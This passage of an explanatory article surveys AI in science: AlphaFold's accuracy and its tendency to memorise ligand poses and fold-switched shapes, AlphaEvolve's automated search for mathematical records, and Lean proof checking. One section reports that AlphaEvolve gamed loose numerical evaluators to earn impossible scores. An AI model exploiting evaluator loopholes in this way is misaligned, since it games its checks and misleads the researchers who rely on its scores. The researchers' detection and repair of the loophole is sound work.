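AlphaFold 2 gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, its own estimate of the prediction's accuracy there. Jumper and colleagues tested these scores on 10,795 protein chains that were newer than the training data. On average, a chain with a confidence of 80 had a measured accuracy of about 79 on the same scale. The correlation across chains was 0.76, so individual scores could still be far off. Accurate confidence scores make a prediction much more useful, because biologists can see which parts to rely on before anyone does the experiment.

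### The 2020 contest

At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 Å for protein backbones, the chains without their side branches. The next-best of the 146 entries had a median error of 2.8 Å. With side branches included, the medians were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å. The comparison covers 87 domains, which are compact units within proteins, and each error is the root-mean-square deviation over the best-fitting 95 per cent of a domain.

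AlphaFold 2 also led CASP's ranking, which adds up how far each group scored above the average on each target. Its total was 244.0, against 92.1 for the second-placed team, BAKER, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who were assessors for that round of CASP and so had no stake in who won, describe the result as an astonishing breakthrough and many of the predictions as essentially indistinguishable from the measured structures.

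The other entrants were research groups that had specialised in this problem for years and had their own software and weeks to work. AlphaFold 2 was therefore superhuman at predicting the shapes of single proteins from their sequences. It also needed few attempts, since five trained networks each produced a prediction and the program chose among them using its confidence score. AlphaFold did this without a perfect simulator like the one AlphaZero used to look ahead in chess, so this is a clear example of foresight outside games.

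The human competitors, however, were predicting protein structures, whereas most structural biologists measure them. *Where to From Here?* reports GDT scores above 90 for about 70 per cent of the targets and calls this accuracy equal or superior to that of experiments. CASP cannot show that predictions are more accurate than experiments, because it treats the measured structure as the right answer. Measured structures are also imperfect, since an experimenter usually fits the atoms to a somewhat blurred map of where the matter is, and CASP generally scores predictions against those fitted atoms. Jumper and colleagues left out the worst-fitting 5 per cent of each domain partly to avoid penalising AlphaFold for flaws in the measurements, though they admit that some of the omitted parts contain real prediction errors.

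Jumper and colleagues tested whether AlphaFold also does well on proteins outside the CASP selection. On 3,144 newer chains with no close relative among the training structures, its median backbone error was 1.46 Å. That is worse than in the contest, but these were whole chains, where a small error in how two domains fit together can misplace everything beyond the joint.

The evolutionary clues were essential. Accuracy fell substantially when the alignment had fewer than about 30 related sequences, and rose little beyond about 100. Removing either of two large sequence databases lowered accuracy on the CASP14 proteins by less than one GDT point, but removing both lowered it by 6.1 points, mostly because predictions for a few proteins got much worse. AlphaFold could predict the shape of an unmeasured protein because many variants of it had already evolved, and biologists had recorded the ones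 that survived.

### AlphaFold 3 and the later contests

DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It uses a diffusion model, which starts with atoms in random positions and removes the randomness step by step. Because it works with atoms directly, it does not need special rules for each type of molecule.

A ligand is a small molecule that attaches to a protein, and the PoseBusters benchmark tests how well programs predict its position and orientation in the protein's binding pocket. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, relay AlphaFold 3's results on this benchmark. AlphaFold 3 placed about 81 per cent of the ligands within 2 Å of their measured positions, compared with 38 per cent for DiffDock,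 the best earlier program that also had to find the pocket. When the programs were given the pocket's location, AlphaFold 3 reached 93 per cent and AutoDock Vina, a conventional physics-based program, about 60 per cent.

CASP has moved on to harder targets. At CASP15 in 2022, its organisers reported a large gain in predicting how several proteins fit together in a complex. They attribute the gain mainly to AlphaFold 2 and methods that other groups built around it. They took the results of CASP16 in 2024 to suggest that progress had reached a plateau.

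Single-protein prediction has plateaued partly because there is little left to improve. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that at least one group predicted the overall fold correctly for every target. In *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) see barely any room for further improvement in the backbone. Predictions of protein complexes still have plenty of room to improve, since even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*.

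Most of those groups relied mainly on AlphaFold, and the best did significantly better than AlphaFold with its default settings. They chose the input sequences carefully, modelled parts of proteins instead of whole ones, and generated huge numbers of candidate structures. AlphaFold 2 had beaten the experts and their tools in 2020, but by 2024 the experts were using AlphaFold themselves, and the program on its own was no longer superhuman at predicting complexes. Some of the winning methods were largely automatic, so this is weak evidence that human judgement improved individual predictions, but people did design the improvements to the methods.

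RNA, a molecule related to DNA, also folds into complicated shapes, but experimenters have measured far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. Predicting RNA structures is therefore close to a test of how AlphaFold-style methods perform with much less data. CASP reports that deep learning was usually no better than classical methods at CASP16 and in a later public competition, and that both failed badly when no related structure was available. A blind contest can reveal this weakness, but success on proteins in the same contest is not evidence of skill in a field with few solved cases to learn from.

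The organisers aimed CASP17, in 2026, at areas where deep learning had yet to succeed, including immune complexes (such as an antibody attached to its target), which they call a major failure area for current methods. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin won several first places, including in single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects among their candidates. The article's information comes from the supercomputer centre, one of the winners, and includes placings but no accuracy figures, so the first place on immune complexes could reflect a breakthrough or only a better result than other weak entries.

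### New structures that resemble old ones

Predictors in a blind contest have not seen the answer, but they may have seen something very similar. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) introduces Runs N' Poses, a benchmark for measuring how much this matters for ligands. It contains 2,600 protein–ligand systems that became public after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff of the models tested, which were AlphaFold 3 and the similar Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1.

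Each system was scored for its similarity to the closest match in the training data. The score multiplies the share of the binding pocket that matches by a measure of how well the two ligands overlap in shape and chemical features. If 80 per cent of the pocket matches and the ligand overlap is 0.5, the similarity is 40 out of 100. A prediction counted as a success if the ligand was within 2 Å of its measured position and its distances to nearby protein atoms were accurate.

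All four programs succeeded much more often on systems that resembled the training data. This held for small and large ligands, for different pocket sizes, and when each cluster of similar systems counted only once. Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the programs largely memorise ligand poses.

An alternative explanation is that the unfamiliar systems are simply harder. To check, the researchers gave a physics-based docking program the measured shape of each pocket and used it to place the ligand. It did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar systems, so the unfamiliar ones were not physically harder. They also tested a program that copies the ligand pose from the most similar training example. On familiar systems, it did almost as well as AlphaFold 3. The structure prediction programs usually got the protein right. More than 90 per cent of AlphaFold 3's predictions had an accurate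 pocket, even though the ligand was often in the wrong place inside it.

About 87 per cent of the complexes in the PoseBusters benchmark score above 50 for similarity to the training data, so AlphaFold 3's 81 per cent mostly measures its performance on familiar cases. It can still be useful for such cases, because drug companies often work on series of closely related molecules. But even with closely related molecules, the programs sometimes reproduced the old pose after a small chemical change had altered the real one.

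No one knows whether AlphaFold 3 beats human experts on unfamiliar ligands. The comparison with the docking program was not fair, because the program had information that no forecaster would have. Škrinjar and colleagues think an experienced computational chemist, working case by case, could get closer to the docking program's performance, but they did not test this. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* reports on another benchmark, in which AlphaFold 3 and related models generally outperformed conventional docking programs but had trouble with new binding poses.

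AlphaFold 2 did much better on proteins without measured relatives, which Škrinjar and colleagues regard as real generalisation. They attribute the difference to evolution. Billions of protein sequences carry information about which amino acids touch, but a newly designed molecule has no evolutionary history with the protein it is supposed to bind. For most drug-like molecules, a program can rely only on the structures in the archive. Consistent with this explanation, the four programs did somewhat better on ligands that had more than 100 close analogues in the training data.

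### Binding sites that should not bind

Masters and colleagues tested the same kind of program on CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. AlphaFold 3 placed the ATP within 0.2 Å of its measured position. The researchers then changed every amino acid in the binding site to glycine, the smallest one, which removed nearly everything that held the ATP in place. AlphaFold 3 and three other programs still put the ATP in the same site in much the same pose.

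Next, they filled the site with 11 copies of phenylalanine, a bulky, oily amino acid that should have pushed the ATP out. Some programs adjusted the pose, but all the programs still favoured the original site, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a pair that was not, MEK1 and a drug-like inhibitor. Three of the four programs again kept the ligand in place. MEK1 is only a partial control, because it and CDK2 are both kinases, a large family of proteins, and the archive contains many kinases with molecules in the same pocket.

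The researchers then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes with the same kinds of disruptive changes. Among its confident predictions, 78 per cent had the right pose before any change, and between 42 and 52 per cent still had the original pose afterwards, depending on the type of change. The changes therefore affected the predictions, but in more than half of the cases that AlphaFold 3 had originally got right, it left the ligand where it should no longer physically bind. In another test, the researchers gradually altered a sugar so that it could form fewer bonds with its pocket. AlphaFold 3 moved the sugar out gradually, while Chai-1 moved it out at the first change.

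Nobody made these altered proteins in a laboratory, so the claim that the ligands would leave relies on chemical reasoning. That reasoning is hard to dispute for a pocket full of phenylalanine. The test setup is also a problem, because the programs have to put the ligand somewhere, and the archive they learn from consists of molecules that did bind, with hardly any examples of molecules that failed to bind. A low confidence score could have served as a warning, but Masters and colleagues found that the share of unchanged poses depended little on confidence.

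The program made excellent predictions for existing proteins, but its predictions often stayed the same after a change that should have reversed them. This is a serious weakness for someone deciding which molecule to make, because planning often requires predicting what a change would do.

### Proteins with two shapes

Some proteins switch between two quite different folds, often in response to another molecule. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tested whether AlphaFold can find both folds of 92 such proteins. Both folds of most or all of these proteins were probably in the programs' training data. AlphaFold 3 found both folds for only 7 of them. Several versions of AlphaFold combined, including two methods designed to produce more varied shapes, found both for 32 (35 per cent) in more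 than 280,000 predictions.

Even that count is generous, because a protein qualified as a success if both folds appeared anywhere among thousands of predictions. A biologist without the measured structures would need the confidence scores to pick them out, and those scores were misleading. With the most successful method, about 30 per cent of all predictions matched neither real fold, but among the top-ranked predictions the share was nearly 70 per cent. AlphaFold 2's confidence also did no better than chance at identifying the lower-energy, more stable fold.

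For seven fold-switching proteins that were not in the training data, AlphaFold found the second fold of only one, after roughly 280,000 further predictions. With so small a sample, one success or none would happen by chance about a quarter of the time even if the true success rate were still 35 per cent. However, AlphaFold had many more chances to find the second fold of these proteins, with about 40,000 predictions for each, compared with about 3,000 for each of the 92.

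Some of the researchers who developed methods for varying the shapes had proposed that AlphaFold combines evolutionary clues with what it has learned about which shapes have low energy. Chakravarty and colleagues argue that some of its successes come from recalling structures in its training set. Another program had found evolutionary evidence for both folds in 56 of the 92 proteins, and AlphaFold 2 missed the second fold in 35 of those. Schafer and Porter (2024), in *AlphaFold2’s training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*, tested this more directly by checking whether a version of the network trained on fewer structures could predict second folds that were not in its training data. They concluded that AlphaFold 2's predictions of second folds depend on its training set.

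Jumper and colleagues wrote that AlphaFold 2 was trained to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. That structure is a good guide to the real shape of most proteins, but for a protein that switches between shapes, the data bank may have only the one that was easier to measure. CASP cannot easily reveal this problem, because its targets are also structures that experimenters managed to solve. The contest added tests of proteins with several shapes to address this, but some of those targets have been measured only at low resolution, which makes the scoring less certain.

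### Filling the gaps

Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind and helped develop AlphaFold 3, accepts part of this criticism, acknowledging that the model was less accurate in benchmarks on structures unlike its training examples. In February 2026, the company announced a successor for drug design, IsoDDE, and claimed that in its own test the new model more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest part of Runs N' Poses. Dubach, a blogger, puts the figures at 50 per cent for IsoDDE and roughly 23 per cent for AlphaFold 3. If the result holds up, memorisation is a weakness of particular models more than a fixed limit of the approach, although IsoDDE would still get half of the unfamiliar cases wrong.

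More training data might also help, but the kind of data seems to matter. Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, was trained on more than 25,000 additional entries from the Protein Data Bank. Škrinjar and colleagues found that this made more of the test systems similar to its training data but did not noticeably improve its predictions for dissimilar ones. IRIB News' *هوش مصنوعی با دادههای محرمانه، سرعت کشف دارو را افزایش میدهد*, an Iranian report that cites the journal *Nature*, says that a group of drug companies trained a model called OpenFold3 on more than 20,000 of their own confidential structures and greatly improved its accuracy. Company archives contain many drug molecules attached to proteins, which the public archive lacks. Training on these structures could teach a model more general rules about binding, or it could only improve predictions for the companies' next molecules because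 they resemble the earlier ones. A test that sorts results by similarity to the training data, as Runs N' Poses does, would help distinguish these possibilities.

General-purpose AI systems have not yet caught up with specialised ones at AlphaFold's original task. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's latest language models matched or beat specialised programs on most of the protein tasks it tried, including the design of small proteins that attach to a chosen target, but were still clearly weak at predicting complete protein structures. The best-documented case of superhuman prediction in science therefore still comes from programs built for that one problem and trained on an archive that took experimenters decades to assemble.

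## AlphaEvolve and automated searches for algorithms

AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without checking its answer against a measurement. In algorithm design and some areas of mathematics, a program can score an answer in seconds or minutes, so an AI system can make a huge number of attempts and keep the best. Google DeepMind has set records this way, some on problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. A new record shows that the system and the people who set it up found something better than anyone had published, but it is weaker evidence of foresight than a correct prediction.

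### AlphaTensor and FunSearch

AlphaTensor (2022) worked only on multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, with as few multiplications as possible. It treated the task as a single-player game and learned from its own attempts, much as AlphaZero had learned chess. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) recount in *AlphaEvolve* that AlphaTensor found a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications, where the best general method needed 49. But the new method works only in an arithmetic with two numbers, 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. Adding and subtracting are the same operation there, so a method can be correct in that arithmetic but wrong for ordinary numbers.

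FunSearch (2023) used a language model to write short Python functions that each build a mathematical object. A scoring program graded the objects, and FunSearch gave the better functions back to the model as examples to improve on. Searching through programs can avoid many dead ends, because many elegant objects have a short description in code and messy near-misses often don't. FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. It needed millions of samples from small language models, and larger models did not help, which suggests that the number of attempts mattered more than the quality of each one.

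### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It can rewrite whole files of code and uses much stronger language models. A person first supplies a program to improve, which can be very crude, and an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate and returns a score. The evaluator is the verifier in these searches.

Take the kissing problem, which asks how many spheres of the same size can touch a central one without overlapping. On a table, six coins fit around a seventh. In 11 dimensions, the record before AlphaEvolve was 592 spheres, and mathematicians had proved only that no more than 868 could fit. To try for 593, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, had AlphaEvolve propose 593 directions from the centre. The evaluator placed a sphere of radius 1 in each direction, with its centre $\mathbf{x}_i$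 at distance 2 from the origin, and added up the overlaps:

$$L = \sum_{i<j} \max\left(0,\; 2 - \|\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{x}_j\|\right).$$

If $L$ is zero, no two spheres overlap and the arrangement is a new record. Computers round numbers, so the researchers accepted a value below about $10^{-20}$ and then used a mathematical argument to turn the near-solution into an exact one.

In each cycle, AlphaEvolve picks a parent program and a few others as inspiration from a database of earlier programs, and puts them into a prompt with their scores and any advice from the user. A language model then proposes a change by giving a passage of code to find and a passage to replace it with. The original system used two Gemini models, a fast one to produce many proposals and a stronger one for occasional better ideas. AlphaEvolve applies the change, the evaluator runs and scores the new program, and both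 program and score go into the database. High-scoring programs are more likely to become parents, but the database also preserves variety, because a mediocre program with an unusual approach may lead to a good one later.

In most of the mathematical work, AlphaEvolve evolved search procedures instead of solutions. The evaluator gave each procedure a fixed time, such as 100 or 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best arrangement found so far. A call to a language model is slow and expensive, but the procedure it writes can test millions of arrangements at little cost. A run typically needs thousands of calls, so it can test billions of arrangements.

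People chose the scores for these problems, and their choice affects how well the search works. A score that only counted how many spheres fit would not distinguish a near miss from a bad arrangement, whereas the sum of overlaps shows whether a small move helped. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues likewise found that a score based on distances worked better and faster than they would expect from counting contacts.

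### The first set of records

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. Many of the matched results are probably the best possible, so AlphaEvolve probably beat more than 20 per cent of the results that could be improved, though the exact share is unknown.

In the 11-dimensional kissing problem, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the old record. Most of its other gains were also small. For the minimum overlap problem, which Paul Erdős posed in the 1950s, it lowered the best upper bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. In one packing of hexagons into a larger hexagon, it reduced the larger hexagon's side length from 4.000 to 3.942, a comparatively large improvement.

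The significance of a new record depends on how much effort went into the previous one, which varies a lot. One of the announced improvements concerned an uncertainty principle, a limit on how tightly a function and its frequency spectrum can both be confined. AlphaEvolve used one particular approach to the problem and lowered that approach's upper bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. But in their fuller account, Georgiev and colleagues cite an earlier and much better bound of 0.32831, which other mathematicians had reached by describing the functions differently.

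### Multiplying 4-by-4 matrices

Matrix multiplication is a better test, because researchers have worked on it for decades with theory and specialised software. The usual way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that uses seven, plus some extra additions. A 4-by-4 matrix can be treated as a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so applying the method twice takes $7 \times 7 = 49$ multiplications instead of 64.

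Methods of this kind form $R$ products, each of which multiplies a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix $A$ by a weighted sum of entries from the second matrix $B$. Every entry of the answer $C$ is then a weighted sum of the products:

$$m_r = \Big(\sum_{i,j} u^{(r)}_{ij} a_{ij}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i,j} v^{(r)}_{ij} b_{ij}\Big), \qquad c_{ij} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} w^{(r)}_{ij} m_r .$$

The weights $u$, $v$ and $w$ define the method. The task is to find weights that always give the right answer with $R$ as small as possible.

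Saving one multiplication matters because the method also works when the entries are themselves large matrices. To multiply two $N$-by-$N$ matrices, divide each into a 4-by-4 arrangement of blocks, apply the method, and do the same within each block product. If $M(N)$ is the number of multiplications, then

$$M(N) = R \cdot M(N/4), \qquad \text{so} \qquad M(N) = N^{\log_4 R}.$$

The exponent is $\log_4 49 \approx 2.807$ with $R = 49$ and $\log_4 48 \approx 2.792$ with $R = 48$. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, which take six levels of division, the number of multiplications falls from $49^6$, about 13.8 billion, to $48^6$, about 12.2 billion, a 12 per cent reduction. Theorists have had methods with lower exponents, below 2.4, since the 1980s, but these help only with matrices far too large to occur in practice.

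Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications also existed before AlphaEvolve, as Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, but nobody could apply them recursively. The following identity shows why:

$$x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 = (x_1+y_2)(x_2+y_1) - x_1x_2 - y_1y_2 .$$

The right-hand side has three multiplications instead of two, but $x_1x_2$ depends only on a row of the first matrix and $y_1y_2$ only on a column of the second, so each can be reused for many entries of the answer. For 4-by-4 matrices, the method needs 48 multiplications: 32 products that mix row and column entries, 8 for the rows and 8 for the columns. The identity assumes that $y_2x_2 = x_2y_2$, which is true of numbers but generally not of matrices, so the method fails when the entries are themselves matrix blocks.

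AlphaEvolve's method also uses 48 multiplications, but it does not rely on swapping the order of factors, so it works at every level of the recursion. According to Novikov and colleagues, it is the first such method for matrices of complex numbers (numbers that may include the square root of −1), and it came 56 years after Strassen's. It also works for matrices of real numbers, though its intermediate steps use complex numbers.

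The researchers started AlphaEvolve with a standard optimisation program that adjusts the weights gradually until the answers are right. AlphaEvolve improved this program through 15 successive changes. It added random noise, smaller starting weights, and a penalty that pulled the weights towards whole and half numbers. The evaluator scored each version by the fewest multiplications it achieved and by how often it reached that number from different random starts. The evaluator also rounded the weights to whole or half numbers before checking them, so a method that passed was exactly correct.

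AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 matrix sizes. For 3-by-3 matrices, it only matched the 23 multiplications mathematicians reached in 1976. But its result for 4-by-4 matrices was superhuman in a strict sense, because capable people had used good software to try to beat 49 multiplications and failed.

### Sixty-seven more problems

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, later tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, some of which had known solutions. The system matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several. The researchers also reported the failures, even for problems they had tried only briefly, which makes their study much more informative than a list of records.

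AlphaEvolve succeeded on a problem about how flat the overlap of a function with itself can be. In a quick experiment, it raised the lower bound from 0.8892 to 0.8962. Two researchers, Boyer and Li, then independently reached 0.9016 using gradient methods, a standard technique that repeatedly moves a solution in the direction that improves it fastest. After seeing this, Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer. It also found gradient methods, combined them with other tricks, and reached 0.961 with a function made of 50,000 steps.

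In a few cases, AlphaEvolve also found a general pattern. For the finite field Kakeya problem, which asks for the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction, it produced a three-dimensional construction that works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Two other DeepMind systems then proved that the construction works and checked the proof formally. The construction improved on earlier ones only in the smaller terms of the formula for the set's size.

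AlphaEvolve did worse at finding polynomials whose coefficients are all 1 or −1 and whose size varies as little as possible around a circle. Its results were comparable to earlier ones up to about degree 40 and got worse at higher degrees. On a problem about sets of whole numbers in which no two differ by a perfect square, it quickly reproduced the known record but didn't improve on it. It also failed to find counterexamples to several famous conjectures, but this is hard to interpret because the conjectures may be true.

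In one case, a disappointing score from AlphaEvolve led researchers to find their own mistake. They thought they knew exactly when an inequality about polynomials holds, and asked AlphaEvolve to confirm this by finding polynomials that ruled out every other case. It couldn't rule out as much as they expected. When they looked at its best polynomials, they realised that they had overlooked a consequence of one of their assumptions. They then proposed two sharper inequalities, which another mathematician, Tang, later proved.

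The method has also contributed to complexity theory, the study of which problems computers can solve efficiently. Georgiev and colleagues cite work by Nagda and others, who used AlphaEvolve to establish new hardness results for two problems: finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and dividing a network into groups with as many links as possible between them. A hardness result here shows that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always get close to the best answer. A search for finite objects can therefore prove something about all efficient algorithms, if people have worked out what would follow from finding one.

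### Loopholes in the evaluators

AlphaEvolve sometimes earned high scores without solving the problem, which Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". In the first problem they tried, the score depended on integrals of a function, which the evaluator estimated numerically. AlphaEvolve could suggest any function, and it always ended up with a wildly irregular one that made the estimates inaccurate and the scores impossibly high. Something similar can happen if a function has to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks only a thousand points, because the function can dip below zero between them.

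The researchers recognised the problem partly because the scores were impossible. They dealt with it by restricting the allowed answers to simple step functions, or by using exact arithmetic, which is slower but leaves no rounding errors to exploit. This is an example of Goodhart's law in mathematics, where it is relatively easy to define a correct answer. Chemists who rely on a proxy assay usually have no theorem they can use to identify impossible scores.

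### How much the experts contributed

Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, which they consider much less than a conventional computer search would need. But they had learned from experience how to write the prompts, and they found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that steered it towards valid solutions.

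A small hint sometimes helped AlphaEvolve find better solutions. Nikodym sets are certain sets of points in a finite grid with $q^2$ points, and one problem was to find Nikodym sets that leave out as many points as possible. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of $q \log q$ points. The researchers told it that leaving out about $q^{3/2}$ was possible, but not how. It immediately found sets that left out a constant fraction of that number, and eventually reached the full amount.

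Another problem was to find a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number up to some limit. AlphaEvolve failed to beat the existing bound of 2.6571 until the researchers chose a known construction from algebra and gave the system code for it. AlphaEvolve's search then lowered the bound to 2.6390.

### Comparisons with plain sampling

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared evolutionary search with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems to find out how much the evolutionary search itself contributes. The first method asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran without errors, and asks for another batch. Neither method favours high-scoring programs during the search. AlphaEvolve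 is not public, so the researchers used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system, and gave every method the same family of models, the same basic prompt and a budget of 20 dollars per problem.

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Samples in batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
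| Circles packed in a square | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling in batches matched or beat it on six. The batch method also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, probably with less money and less expert advice. The models could not have memorised AlphaEvolve's results, because their training data ended before those results were published. The main weakness of the comparison is that ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, because runs were expensive.

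The prompt and the way the problem was formulated made more difference than the search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem includes the best known result and advice such as placing larger circles near the centre. ShinkaEvolve reached its record in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. Gideoni and colleagues also rewrote the uncertainty problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions. Every method then improved from 0.3521 to 0.3482, a much larger gain than any of them had made on the original version. This is still much worse than the 0.32831 that mathematicians had already reached with their own formulation.

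The kissing problem is the big exception. No method in the comparison got above 438 spheres, while AlphaEvolve reached 593. When Novikov and colleagues switched off evolution on this problem and on matrix multiplication, giving the language model the same starting program every time, the results were clearly worse. Building a good arrangement of spheres seems to take a long series of improvements, so feedback may be essential there. But ShinkaEvolve also uses feedback and did worse than both simple methods, so AlphaEvolve's advantage could equally have come from a larger budget or better instructions.

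Other results from the past year also suggest that the details of the evolutionary search are not decisive. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Gideoni and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tsoukalas and others in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs of open theorems, at a cost of hundreds of dollars per experiment. Later systems have an advantage, though, because their developers can look up what AlphaEvolve achieved, and the Nikodym experiment showed how much it can help to know that a better answer exists.

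Gideoni and colleagues also tested searches for sequences of language-model calls that answer questions from a mathematics competition. The same design gets a different score each time, so the top scorer in a search is often a lucky one. The winning designs' accuracy fell by more than 10 per cent on new questions. A handwritten design, which asks the model several times and takes the most common answer, fell by only about 5 per cent and beat all of them. Harder questions probably caused part of the drop, but the winning designs also scored lower when the researchers retested them on the original questions. When they retested the most promising designs before choosing a winner, independent sampling found one about as good as the handwritten design.

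### Foresight or trial and error?

One reason to attribute AlphaEvolve's results to trial and error is that a single run can test billions of arrangements. AlphaEvolve also doesn't predict which programs will score well, and far more of its programs fail than succeed. When the evaluator had a loophole, the search exploited it, as one would expect from a process that responds only to the score.

However, the success of plain sampling is also evidence that the language models' proposals are good before any feedback. Random edits to a computer program almost always break it, and no feasible number of them would produce a record-level circle packing. A language model reached that level, or came close, with $20 worth of attempts. AlphaEvolve also needs only thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions, and Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls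 as an expensive one on a fairly easy problem. Better models therefore waste fewer attempts, which is a modest form of foresight.

Much of this skill looks like knowledge of standard techniques. On some classical inequalities with known solutions, AlphaEvolve produced the right function within one or two steps, apparently because the language model recognised the problem. It did not seem to recognise the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, another solved problem, as the researchers had written it. It reached 1.508 by searching and about 1.533 with hints, both short of the true value of about 1.568. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding results already within reach of current mathematics, where the obstacle was the time needed to find the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

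The results are therefore superhuman on some well-specified subproblems, but they come mainly from large-scale trial and error, guided by a model that makes sensible proposals. This approach requires attempts that are easy to run and score, and Novikov and colleagues say that tasks requiring experiments by hand are outside AlphaEvolve's scope. A more direct test of foresight would be to have the language model rank new programs before anyone runs them, and compare its ranking with one from experienced programmers.

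## Machine-checked proofs of open mathematical problems

AlphaEvolve could earn impossible scores when its evaluator had a loophole. The proof checker Lean leaves far less room for such loopholes, and in 2026 AI companies used it to support claims about some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. A 2025 episode involved a mistake that no proof checker can catch.

In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that the language model GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and had partial results on another eleven. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of them online. Bloom replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports.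 The researchers involved admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts.

Finding those papers was useful, and the mathematician Terence Tao considered such literature searches the most immediate benefit of AI to his field. But the episode was a case of leakage rather than evidence of new mathematics, because the answers were in GPT-5's sources. Lean would not have revealed this, since a proof from 1970 passes its check just as a new one does. People still have to search the literature to find out whether a proof is new.

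### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians turned to machine checking partly because some proofs had become too long for referees. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. After four years, a panel of twelve referees was only "99 per cent sure" that it was correct, according to the Spanish technology site Xataka. Hales then started a project to check the proof by computer, which ran from 2003 to 2014.

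In Lean, a statement is a kind of specification, and a proof is an object that meets it. To prove that every whole number has a larger one, you write a function that takes any number $n$ and returns $n+1$, along with a proof that $n+1$ is larger than $n$. Similarly, a proof that $A$ implies $B$ is a function that turns any proof of $A$ into a proof of $B$. One of Lean's basic rules is therefore

$$\frac{f : A \to B \qquad a : A}{f(a) : B}.$$

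If $f$ turns proofs of $A$ into proofs of $B$, and $a$ is a proof of $A$, then applying $f$ to $a$ gives a proof of $B$. The proof of a deep theorem has a huge number of steps like this, and a small program called the kernel checks every one.

People don't write proofs in that much detail. They use shortcuts, which a much larger program, the elaborator, translates into the kernel's language. If the elaborator makes a mistake in a proof, the kernel should reject the result, so users mainly have to trust the kernel. They also rely on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that human experts have reviewed.

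If a proof passes, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, as long as the kernel has no bug.

### Four questions about a Lean proof

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London sets out four questions to ask about a Lean proof, especially one that an AI system wrote:

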